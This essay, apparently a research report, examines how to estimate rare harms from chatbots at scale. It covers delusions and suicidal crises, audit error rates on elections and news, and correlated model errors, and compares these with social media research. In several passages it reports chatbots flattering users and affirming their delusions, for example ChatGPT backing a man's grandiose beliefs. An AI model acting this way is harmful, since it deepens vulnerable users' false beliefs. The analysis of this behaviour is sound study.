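OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users instead of conversations. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that, shortly before these estimates were published, OpenAI's chief executive said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. With that many users, the first two percentages would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

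OpenAI cautions that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that finding most of the relevant conversations means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of other users would flag 0.07% of all users, and more than 40% of those flagged would be false alarms.

We also can't tell from the weekly rates what share of users are affected in a year. For signs of psychosis or mania, it could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same users showed them every week, to about 3.6%, if different users did each week.

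OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%. Clinicians helped define a good reply, but when they rated replies themselves, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The 65% figure describes ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI did not report whether fewer users became ill.

### Would these people have been ill anyway?

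Neither company's figures show how much harm its chatbot causes. Some users would have been in crisis without it, and some may have turned to it because they were in crisis. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, argues that the number of reported delusions is unsurprising given how many people use chatbots. By his own account, his figures are very rough:

- About 64 million people have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and up to 18 million of them are prone to religious delusions. That is one in every 444 people in the world.
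- If the one billion people who use chatbots each week are typical, about 2.25 million of them are prone to such delusions.
- Masley assumes, based on a news article, that 10,000 people have come to believe that a chatbot is God. That is one in 100,000 users, and less than 0.5% of those already prone to religious delusions.

Masley adds that reports became more common in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT's user numbers were also growing fast. He thinks people who develop delusions while using a chatbot would probably have found similar material through Google. He also thinks nobody would be surprised if thousands of YouTube users believed God was speaking to them through the site's recommendations.

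The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. Masley's 64 million people with either disorder are 0.8% of the world's population. If ChatGPT's users have these disorders at the same rate, and one in eleven of those who do shows signs of psychosis or mania in their chats in a given week, that would account for all of OpenAI's estimate, even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill.

Masley's argument is a good reason not to treat 560,000 people a week as victims of ChatGPT. It shows that existing illness could explain the reports, but not that it does. The hypothetical chatbot's users would have two million bad outcomes without it, more than enough to explain any collection of news stories, but the chatbot still causes 20,000 more.

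His claim that users have to wrestle with ChatGPT before it will say anything crazy is also doubtful. In the Anthropic study, Claude most often risked distorting users' picture of reality by flattering and agreeing with them, although most of these users were actively seeking confirmation. In OpenAI's tests, an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in only 27% of mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the updated version. OpenAI chose those conversations to be difficult, so 27% is not the rate in ordinary use.

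Some vulnerable people also use chatbots more often than others do. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. People whose answers suggested an elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot. Among people who had tried one, however, 22% of those at elevated risk used it several times a day, compared with 10% of those at low risk, so elevated risk was more common among these frequent users (47%) than among less frequent users (26%).

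This strengthens Masley's argument in one respect, because conversation logs will contain more signs of illness than we would expect from the number of users alone. It also means any harmful influence would reach vulnerable people more often. The survey can't show whether frequent use raises the risk or being at risk leads to more frequent use, and its questionnaire screens for possible risk but does not diagnose illness.

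### What clinicians describe

Some clinicians think chatbots can contribute to delusions as well as reveal an existing illness. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree with people, treats it as reasonable. The user becomes more confident and says so. Because the chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, it now has more text expressing the suspicion to build on. The user may also spend less time with people who would disagree. The paper's title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

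The researchers tested this idea in 300 simulated conversations, with one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing an employee worried about an incident at work and another playing the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The loop can therefore occur between two language models, but the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no real person took part. Two members of the team report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics.

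Anthropic's logs partly fit this account, since conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality usually escalated. However, delusions can also escalate without a chatbot. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, clinicians describe a slower change, in which a minority of users drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. This change would be hard to see in a study that examined each conversation separately.

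A chatbot could also change the timing of an illness. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers one of his patients takes at the start of a manic episode. The showers are a symptom of the mania, and heavy chatbot use could be too. Alternatively, a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. If it moved an episode from next year to this year, a one-year study would record an extra case, but a two-year study would not.

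Case reports show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

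This case is hard to reconcile with the view that chatbots affect only people who are already ill. But psychotic disorders often begin around his age, and some first episodes would coincide with heavy chatbot use by chance. ChatGPT clearly influenced what he believed, but he might have become manic that spring anyway.

In other cases, the illness came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he started spending most evenings with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several contributing factors and not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of this literature, concludes that such reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis but can't establish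 that it does. Causation is similarly hard to establish in lawsuits over individual deaths.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reported on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Since researchers selected the users because they were delusional, the analysis can't show how often chatbots make people delusional, and collecting more conversations from such users wouldn't change that.

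### What health records add

Psychiatric Times reported in October 2025 that its contributors knew of no systematic monitoring of harm from chatbots. Researchers have since searched the records of two large psychiatric services.

The first search, led by Østergaard, covered nearly 54,000 patients in Denmark. It found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or for company. The researchers say the study does not establish a causal link. Østergaard believes they saw only "the tip of the iceberg", because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots.

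Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They identified 28 patients (0.013%) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases. It seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

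Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned only harmless use of AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. This is plausible, but doctors may also ask more about a patient's recent life when the illness is new, and so be more likely to record chatbot use.

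Bergson and colleagues also say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, which include a figure of 0.01% of messages. The similarity is a coincidence, because the 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years and the 0.01% is a share of messages.

Searches like these can miss most of the harm, because chatbot use appears in a note only if the subject comes up and somebody writes it down. They can also include patients whose illness would have followed the same course without the chatbot. Neither study compared patients with similar people who did not use chatbots, so neither provides a relative risk.

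### Searching for concentrated harm

Researchers have several ways to look for severe harm to a few people in a trial, and they need far fewer participants if they can predict who is vulnerable. The table assumes that one user in 100 shifts by one SD and nobody else is affected.

| What the trial compares | People needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Average score of all users | 157,000 |
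| Share of users more than 2 SD above the original mean | about 195,000 |
| Average score in a tenth of users that includes everyone affected | 15,700 |
| Average score of exactly those affected | 1,570 |

In the last two rows, researchers recruit ordinary users but analyse only the vulnerable subgroup. If they recruited only from that subgroup, they would need 1,570 people per group when the subgroup is a tenth of users, and 16 when it contains exactly those affected.

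Predictions are rarely that good. The best method in the dementia study placed only 31.9% of later cases in the highest-risk fifth. If a test for vulnerability to chatbots did no better, the average effect in its highest-risk fifth would be 0.016 SD. A trial of ordinary users would need about 310,000 people per group to detect that effect, twice as many as it would need to detect the overall average effect. Recruiting only from the highest-risk fifth would reduce the number to about 62,000 per group but leave out two-thirds of the people affected.

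Researchers should name their subgroups before they see the data. If they tested 20 unrelated subgroups in a trial of a harmless chatbot, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. A stricter threshold can lower this chance to 5%, but each subgroup would then need about 90% more people.

Showing that an effect differs between two groups is even harder. If a chatbot shifted women's scores by 0.015 SD and men's by 0.005 SD, detecting that difference would take about 630,000 people in each of the treatment and control groups, half of them women. That is four times as many as detecting the average effect would take, although the difference and the average effect are both 0.01 SD.

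Researchers can also look at the tail of the distribution, the people with the worst scores. They don't have to predict who is vulnerable, and they need a sample only about a quarter larger than for the average. This works less well for an effect spread evenly over all users, which would take about 1.2 million people per group to detect above the 2 SD cut-off. For very rare outcomes, even a large trial may have too few cases in the tail. If researchers find none, they can use the rule of three only to put an upper limit on the rate.

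Machine learning can find vulnerable groups that researchers did not specify in advance. An algorithm searches for combinations of characteristics, such as age, past illness and late-night use, that go with larger effects. Because some of the patterns it finds will be due to chance, researchers should run the search on half of the data and test the predictions on the other half. Suppose a trial has 157,000 people per group, and researchers test only the tenth of users predicted to be most vulnerable. The test would then include about 7,850 people per group. If that tenth contained everyone affected, the trial would almost certainly detect the effect. If it contained a third of them, the chance of detecting the effect would be about 55%. If the algorithm selected people no better than chance, it would be about 10%.

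An algorithm that searches for vulnerable groups can use only the characteristics that researchers have recorded. Kallus showed in earlier work that the worst-affected 1% of people fare, on average, at least as badly as the worst-affected 1% that those characteristics can identify. A vulnerable group may therefore exist even if the search finds none.

Conversation logs might provide better warning signs. Sarma's team is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs so that researchers can look for markers of particular illnesses. To find out whether the conversations contributed to an illness, the researchers would also need logs from similar people who stayed well.

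## Error rates found in audits, multiplied by volume

In an audit, researchers put questions they have chosen to a chatbot, rather than studying usage logs of what people happened to ask, and mark the answers according to a fixed rule. This gives an error rate with a confidence interval. If 9% of 4,326 answers are wrong, for example, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 10%. Multiplying such a rate by the number of questions people ask each year can give billions of wrong answers, but that total depends on which questions the researchers chose and what they counted as wrong.

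### Election audits that disagree

*AI and Elections*, published in August 2026 by the American non-profit States United, reports two rounds of tests. In autumn 2025, researchers asked Google's AI search and ChatGPT how to register to vote and when elections would take place in six states. They marked an answer as inaccurate if any claim in it conflicted with the state's official election website. Of Google's 216 answers, 6.9% were inaccurate (95% interval about 4% to 11%), as were 8.2% of ChatGPT's 281 (about 5.5% to 12%).

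In early 2026, the researchers asked a wider set of questions about three states and found no inaccurate answers among 402. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. That limit is too low because Google had started replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists. The marking rule also did not count omissions as inaccuracies, although ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

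*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June on voting rules in ten states. In English, 12% of the answers to ordinary voter questions were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline, so counting omissions as errors raises the rate to 28%. Two answers gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. The researchers chose these states because they had recent rule changes or disputes, so the rate elsewhere may be lower.

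Forum AI, a company, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). AI judges marked the answers and agreed with human experts 86% of the time, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. If the judges were wrong about 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones, a measured error rate of 36% would mean a true rate of about 31%, and a chatbot that made no errors would have a measured rate of 14%.

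### Thousands of answers to 30 questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of AI answers to news questions. In mid-2025, 22 public broadcasters put 30 questions from real audience searches to four assistants, and journalists assessed 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing (31%), such as a link that didn't support the claim. Only 20% had significant problems with accuracy, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader.

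If the 30 questions are a sample of all the news questions people might ask, the margin of error is about four points. The large number of answers makes it seem less than two, but that ignores how much the questions varied in difficulty. The share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing ranged from 9%, for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, to 48%, for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The published rates for the hardest and easiest questions suggest a standard deviation of roughly 11 points between questions, which gives a margin of about 2 × 11/√30. Marking more answers to the same 30 questions would hardly reduce it.

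### Billions of wrong summaries

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes an audit of the summaries above Google's search results. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found the summaries accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded its model. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year.

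Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, reports that a 9% error rate would mean about 225 billion wrong summaries a year. This is correct only if half of all searches produce a summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches and got a summary for 13.7% of them. With that figure, the calculation becomes:

5 trillion × 13.7% × 9% ≈ 62 billion wrong summaries a year

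That is still about 170 million a day, but it combines rates from two different sets of searches. Xu and colleagues used trending topics, while Oumi used a standard test of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be hard for its earlier models. Google fairly objected that the test doesn't reflect what people search for, but this doesn't show that the real error rate is lower.

### Weighting by real use

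Most audits give every product and every question equal weight. The overall failure rate in de la Fuente's audit, counting incomplete answers, was 29%, averaged over six models. OpenAI's model failed in 11% of cases, Google's in 16%, and the other four in about 36.5% on average. According to Comscore's figures for June 2026, ChatGPT received about 50% of Americans' prompts and Gemini 30%. If the remaining 20% went to assistants that perform like the other four, the weighted rate would be:

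0.5 × 11% + 0.3 × 16% + 0.2 × 36.5% ≈ 18%

The mix of questions can matter even more. If nine in ten real news questions were as easy as the one about the World Cup and the rest were as hard as the one about the trade war, 13% of answers would have a significant problem. If the proportions were reversed, 44% would.

A developer could draw its audit questions from its logs in proportion to real use, but it would then test very few of the rare questions where a wrong answer can do the most damage, such as those about drug doses. It could instead test extra questions of this kind and give each one less weight when calculating the overall error rate. Outside auditors don't have the logs, and they tend to ask each question in a fresh conversation, whereas real users add personal details and ask follow-up questions.

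### From a wrong answer to harm

Many of the wrong answers that an audit counts are harmless. One of Google's summaries said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Another told a data analyst that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death. The analyst noticed the mistake because a headline about the death appeared just below the summary.

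A wrong answer does harm only if the user believes it, acts on it and ends up worse off than with their usual source. Here is one way the invented chatbot could cause its 20,000 extra cases:

| Step | Assumed share | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a year | | 20 billion |
| The user asks for advice that could affect the bad outcome | 1% | 200 million |
| The answer is wrong | 5% | 10 million |
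| The user believes it | 50% | 5 million |
| The user acts on it | 10% | 500,000 |
| The user has the bad outcome, but would have avoided it with their usual source | 4% | 20,000 |

An audit measures only the 5%. If each of the last three shares could be from half to twice its assumed value, the total could be from 2,500 to 160,000 cases.

BBC research cited in the EBU report found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (Computer Weekly) reports the Open Data Institute's finding that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice, partly because they miss signs of error. None of these findings shows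 what share of wrong answers people act on.

The last step also depends on how often the usual source is wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's audit didn't measure this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared AI with ordinary search, using 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Compared with search results, chatbots let the false story go unchallenged less often, and AI summaries more often.

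### Errors that everyone shares

A 9% error rate could mean that a model always gets the same nine questions in 100 wrong, or that it gets each question wrong 9% of the time. In the first case, everyone who asks one of those nine questions gets the same wrong answer. Auditors can't tell which is the case if they ask each question only once.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers were inconsistent, and some mistakes recurred, such as presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

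Suppose 1,001 voters all want a new bus route, and each asks an adviser which of two candidates supports it. Every adviser has a 40% chance of being wrong. On average, about 400 voters will be misled, whether the advisers err independently or all the voters get the same answer from one model. But the chance that the wrong candidate wins is less than one in a billion if the advisers err independently, and 40% if all the voters get the same answer.

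Something similar happens in markets. If 1,000 investors each misjudge a company's value by about 10%, in unrelated directions, their average estimate will be off by only about 0.3%, but if they all rely on one model that is off by 10%, their average will also be off by 10%.

When harms simply add up, an error shared by many users changes the risk of a very bad year but not the expected total. If the invented chatbot's 20,000 extra cases came from millions of unrelated mistakes, chance would usually move the yearly count by less than 300. But suppose each year's version had a 10% chance of containing one serious mistake that caused 200,000 cases. The expected number would still be 20,000 a year, but in nine years out of ten the chatbot wouldn't contain the mistake, so an audit would find nothing.

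A shared error can start with a single web page. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he beat other technology journalists. The Star reports that when he searched a day later, Google's summary ranked him first.

Companies that rely on the same model can also make the same mistakes. If ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, a good applicant has about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in five.

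Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. If two firms use the same ranking, the second to choose takes the next name on the list. With its own independent ranking, it might have found a strong applicant whom the first firm overlooked. Each firm may still do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, in which case neither has a reason to stop.

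Later studies tested whether real systems share errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found that some people were misclassified by every available commercial system. Improvements to individual systems rarely reduced the number of these people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match about a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Spreading users across several chatbots may therefore protect them less than one would expect.

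### A trace in everyday language

If a model pushes everyone in the same direction, the effect may show up in a population average even when it is too small to detect in any one person. Word choice is convenient to study because models overuse certain words and researchers have large archives of text and speech.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) estimates how much of a large body of text AI wrote or substantially changed, without classifying individual documents. Suppose a word appears in 1 in 1,000 human sentences and 31 in 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 4 in 1,000 sentences of the text being studied, the AI share is (4 − 1) / (31 − 1), or 10%. The real method combines data on many words. Liang found a sharp rise in AI use in reviews of papers for machine-learning conferences after ChatGPT's release, but no significant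 rise in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

Such a rise could come entirely from people pasting in AI text. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) tested whether people's own language was changing by comparing unscripted science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, 22.1 million words in total. Use of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23% on average (95% interval roughly 10% to 38%, calculated from the test statistic), while synonyms of these words showed no significant change. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or one or two extra uses in about 110 hours of talk, too few for a listener to notice. The change in "delve" by itself was not statistically significant.

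Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the overall rise. Some of it could have come from these podcasts discussing AI more after 2022, since "align", which became much more common, is also a technical term in AI. "Crucial" and "realm", also on the list, became significantly less common. One podcast, Lex Fridman's, supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so the habits of one host and his guests could have affected the result. Comparing speakers who use chatbots with speakers who don't might not settle the question, because non-users can pick up the same words from users.

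## The dispute over social media and adolescent mental health

The dispute over whether social media harms teenagers is the best-documented earlier dispute about a technology that almost everyone in a group uses and that may harm each of them only slightly. *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) discusses the two technologies together as a problem for research on young people.

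The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Social media spread over roughly the same period, as did many other things.

### Surveys and the 0.4% figure

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, analysed three British and American surveys of more than 300,000 teenagers and parents. Researchers using such surveys must choose which questions measure technology use, which measure wellbeing and which differences between teenagers to adjust for. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019) reports over 600 million possible combinations of these choices. Orben and Przybylski ran a large sample of them, a method called specification curve analysis, and found that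 researchers could get a positive association, a negative one or none, depending on the combination they chose.

Overall, technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with wellbeing as technology use did, and wearing glasses had a more negative one. The negative association for being bullied was 4.3 times as large as for technology use.

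The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. That can still mean a noticeable difference in risk. Suppose half of all teenagers are heavy users, wellbeing follows a normal distribution, and doctors worry about the tenth of teenagers with the lowest scores. Then about 11.1% of heavy users would be in that tenth, compared with 8.9% of other teenagers. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for about 11,000 cases in a population of one million teenagers.

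Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020), in *Underestimating digital media harm*, replied directly to the 0.4% study. They are the best-known researchers on the other side, and Jonathan Haidt later wrote the bestseller *The Anxious Generation*. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made similar objections to another paper by Orben and Przybylski, which used time diaries:

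- The exposure was too broad, because "screen time" combined social media with television and phone calls.
- The group was too broad, because the association was stronger among girls, and averaging them with boys hid this.
- The choice of outcomes left out relevant measures, such as a scale of helpful behaviour towards others.
- A straight-line correlation misses a curve. Light users tend to have higher wellbeing than either non-users or heavy users. In Irish data, 12.0% of heavy weekday users had adjustment problems, compared with 6.4% of light users.

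These choices make a large difference. Critics re-ran the specification curve on the same three surveys, but analyzed girls and social media separately and changed some other choices. The typical coefficient was originally between −0.01 and −0.04. In the critics' analysis, it was between −0.11 and −0.24 for girls' social media use. If these coefficients are treated as correlations, social media use explains roughly 1% to 6% of the variation in girls' mental health.

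The two sides also disagree about what to adjust for. Orben and Przybylski adjusted for parents' distress, among other things. If a girl's heavy use upsets her parents and their distress then makes her unhappy, the adjustment removes part of the harm. But if her parents' distress came first, and made her unhappy and led her to spend more time online, leaving out the adjustment makes social media look more harmful than it is. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) used simulations to show that models that ignore such outside influences can produce biased conclusions. A single survey can't show whether the parents' distress or the girl's heavy use came first.

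### How much a small correlation can hide

The Institute for Family Studies' *Six facts about screens and teen mental health* argues that a correlation can be small even when the effect is large. In the original trials of the Salk polio vaccine, the correlation between vaccination and catching polio was only 0.01, yet unvaccinated children were more than three times as likely to catch it.

As with aspirin and heart attacks, the correlation was tiny because few children would have had the illness anyway. The comparison is less helpful for depression, which is common. If teenagers were split equally between light and heavy users, and heavy use tripled the risk of an outcome from 5% to 15%, one teenager in ten would be affected and the correlation would be about 0.17. Heavy use would explain 2.8% of the variation, seven times as much as Orben and Przybylski found.

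For rare outcomes, though, explained variation is almost useless as a measure of total harm. Suppose we compared the invented chatbot's 100 million users with 100 million similar people who didn't use it. Chatbot use would explain about 0.00005% of the variation in who had the bad outcome, even though it caused 20,000 cases.

Researchers have also used survey differences in depression between users and non-users to estimate social media's total effect. Among American girls in eighth grade (aged about 13 or 14), daily social media use rose from 58.6% in 2009 to 83% in 2015. Of those who used it every day, 23.4% were depressed, compared with 14.4% of those who never used it. If social media caused that whole difference, and the new daily users would otherwise have been non-users, the rise in use would have caused depression in about 2.2 more girls per 100 (24.4 × 0.09). Both assumptions favour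 a high estimate, because unhappy girls may use social media more and many of the new daily users had probably used it occasionally before.

Surveys could also underestimate the harm, for the reason Rose gave about smoking. If social media changed friendships throughout a school, a girl without an account would be affected too, and comparing her with her classmates would not reveal the effect. Researchers have to compare whole communities to find it.

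### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then to one group of colleges after another, and to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues matched the dates it reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. They reconstructed most of the dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges that had access. They used difference-in-differences to compare changes in responses at colleges that gained access with changes at colleges whose access had stayed the same.

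One study estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and raised the share of students with depression by two percentage points, from a baseline of 25%. A rough calculation gives a similar increase in depression. The index had a correlation of 0.66 with a standard depression questionnaire, so a shift of 0.085 SD in the index predicts a shift of about 0.056 SD on the questionnaire. If a quarter of students already score above the cut-off for depression, that shift would move about another 1.8% of students above it.

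Several other results fit a causal explanation. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness, and it grew over time after Facebook arrived. Students who lived off campus, and so were more likely to miss social events, were also affected more. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

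Facebook came first to more selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health, so the order was not random. The researchers found similar results when they allowed for different trends and when they used newer methods such as Callaway and Sant'Anna's. But colleges chose whether to take part in each wave of the survey, and on average only 37% of the students they approached responded.

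The survey didn't ask about social media, so the researchers knew which colleges had Facebook but not which students used it. Facebook said about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. If Facebook affected only those students, the effect on each was about 0.10 SD. If it also hurt students without a profile, the effect on users was smaller than that.

The bigger difficulty is applying the result to today's teenagers. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early site had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. Its users were college students, and few had a close substitute for it. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the later rise in severe depression among college students, under what they acknowledge are relatively strong assumptions.

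### Paying people to quit

Random assignment avoids the problem of which colleges got Facebook first. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and those who did reported slightly higher wellbeing. As Braghieri and colleagues note, participants in such experiments know they have quit, and that knowledge or the payment could affect how they say they feel. Allcott's participants also had to use Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and be willing to quit for $102, so they weren't typical users.

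Researchers who combined these experiments have reached conflicting conclusions. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 social media experiments and found an average benefit of about 0.09 SD from reducing use, which was not statistically significant. He concluded that the experiments did not show that social media harms mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had combined breaks of a day with those of several weeks. They argued that quitting may make people feel worse at first, as with other habits, and the longer experiments tended to show a benefit. Their explanation is plausible, but they divided the studies by length after the results were known.

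Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of complete abstinence from social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled about 30 trials, including some in which people only cut down, and found a significant benefit of roughly 0.17 SD. Most of the individual trials are too small to reliably detect an effect of that size. A study of average size in Lemahieu's analysis, with about 234 people per group, has 80% power only for effects of about 0.26 SD or more.

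Ferguson's estimate is almost the same as the 0.085 SD from the college rollout. Ferguson's was taken as evidence that social media does no harm, and the rollout estimate as evidence that it does, mainly because only the rollout estimate was statistically significant.

A far larger experiment, run with Meta before the 2020 US election, had enough participants to detect small effects. Allcott and colleagues (2025) reported that about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts, some for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. Because the participants were adults, the experiment provides little direct evidence about 13-year-olds.

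Each of these trials removes individual people from a network that everyone else keeps using. A girl who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations that her classmates still send through it. If they all quit together, they would make plans some other way, and nobody would be left out. A trial could therefore find that quitting makes people lonelier even if they would all be better off without the platform. A trial could also understate the harm of everyone quitting. Someone who quits alone can still hear the news from friends who stayed, but if everyone quits, some people may lose touch with relatives overseas.

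### The Bradford Hill viewpoints

In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He did not intend them as a checklist, and he wrote that none of them could prove or rule out a cause. Much of the argument over social media has been about these same considerations.

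| Viewpoint | Argument that social media causes harm | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Depression is about twice as common among heavy users as among light users | The correlation across all users is very small |
| Consistency | Many surveys find a link | They may all share the same confounding |
| Gradient | Beyond light use, more hours go with worse wellbeing | Teenagers choose their own hours, and non-users do worse than light users |
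| Coherence | Depression rose as social media spread | Other things changed at the same time |
| Experiment | Longer breaks seem to help | Trials are short, and participants know they have quit |

The sharpest exchange has been over temporality, or whether the supposed cause came first. In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book, Odgers (2024) wrote that the book's central claim "is not supported by science". She argued that when studies find a link over time, it is because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, from Haidt's newsletter After Babel, disputes this and cites a 2025 study by Nagata and colleagues, which followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended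 to be higher a year later, but higher symptoms did not predict more use.

Nagata's study is better evidence than a one-time survey, however large. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026) analysed answers from more than 270,000 teenagers in 47 countries, but each teenager answered only once. Nagata's study still can't rule out a third factor, such as a falling-out with friends that first drives a child online and later makes her depressed.

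Bradford Hill's best example of a strong association was smoking, which raised the death rate from lung cancer about tenfold. No study of social media has found an association nearly that strong. But he also warned against dismissing a cause just because the association was slight, and he thought the evidence needed for an action should depend on how much people would lose by it. He thought fairly weak evidence could justify withdrawing a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up something they enjoyed.

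### Two official reviews in one year

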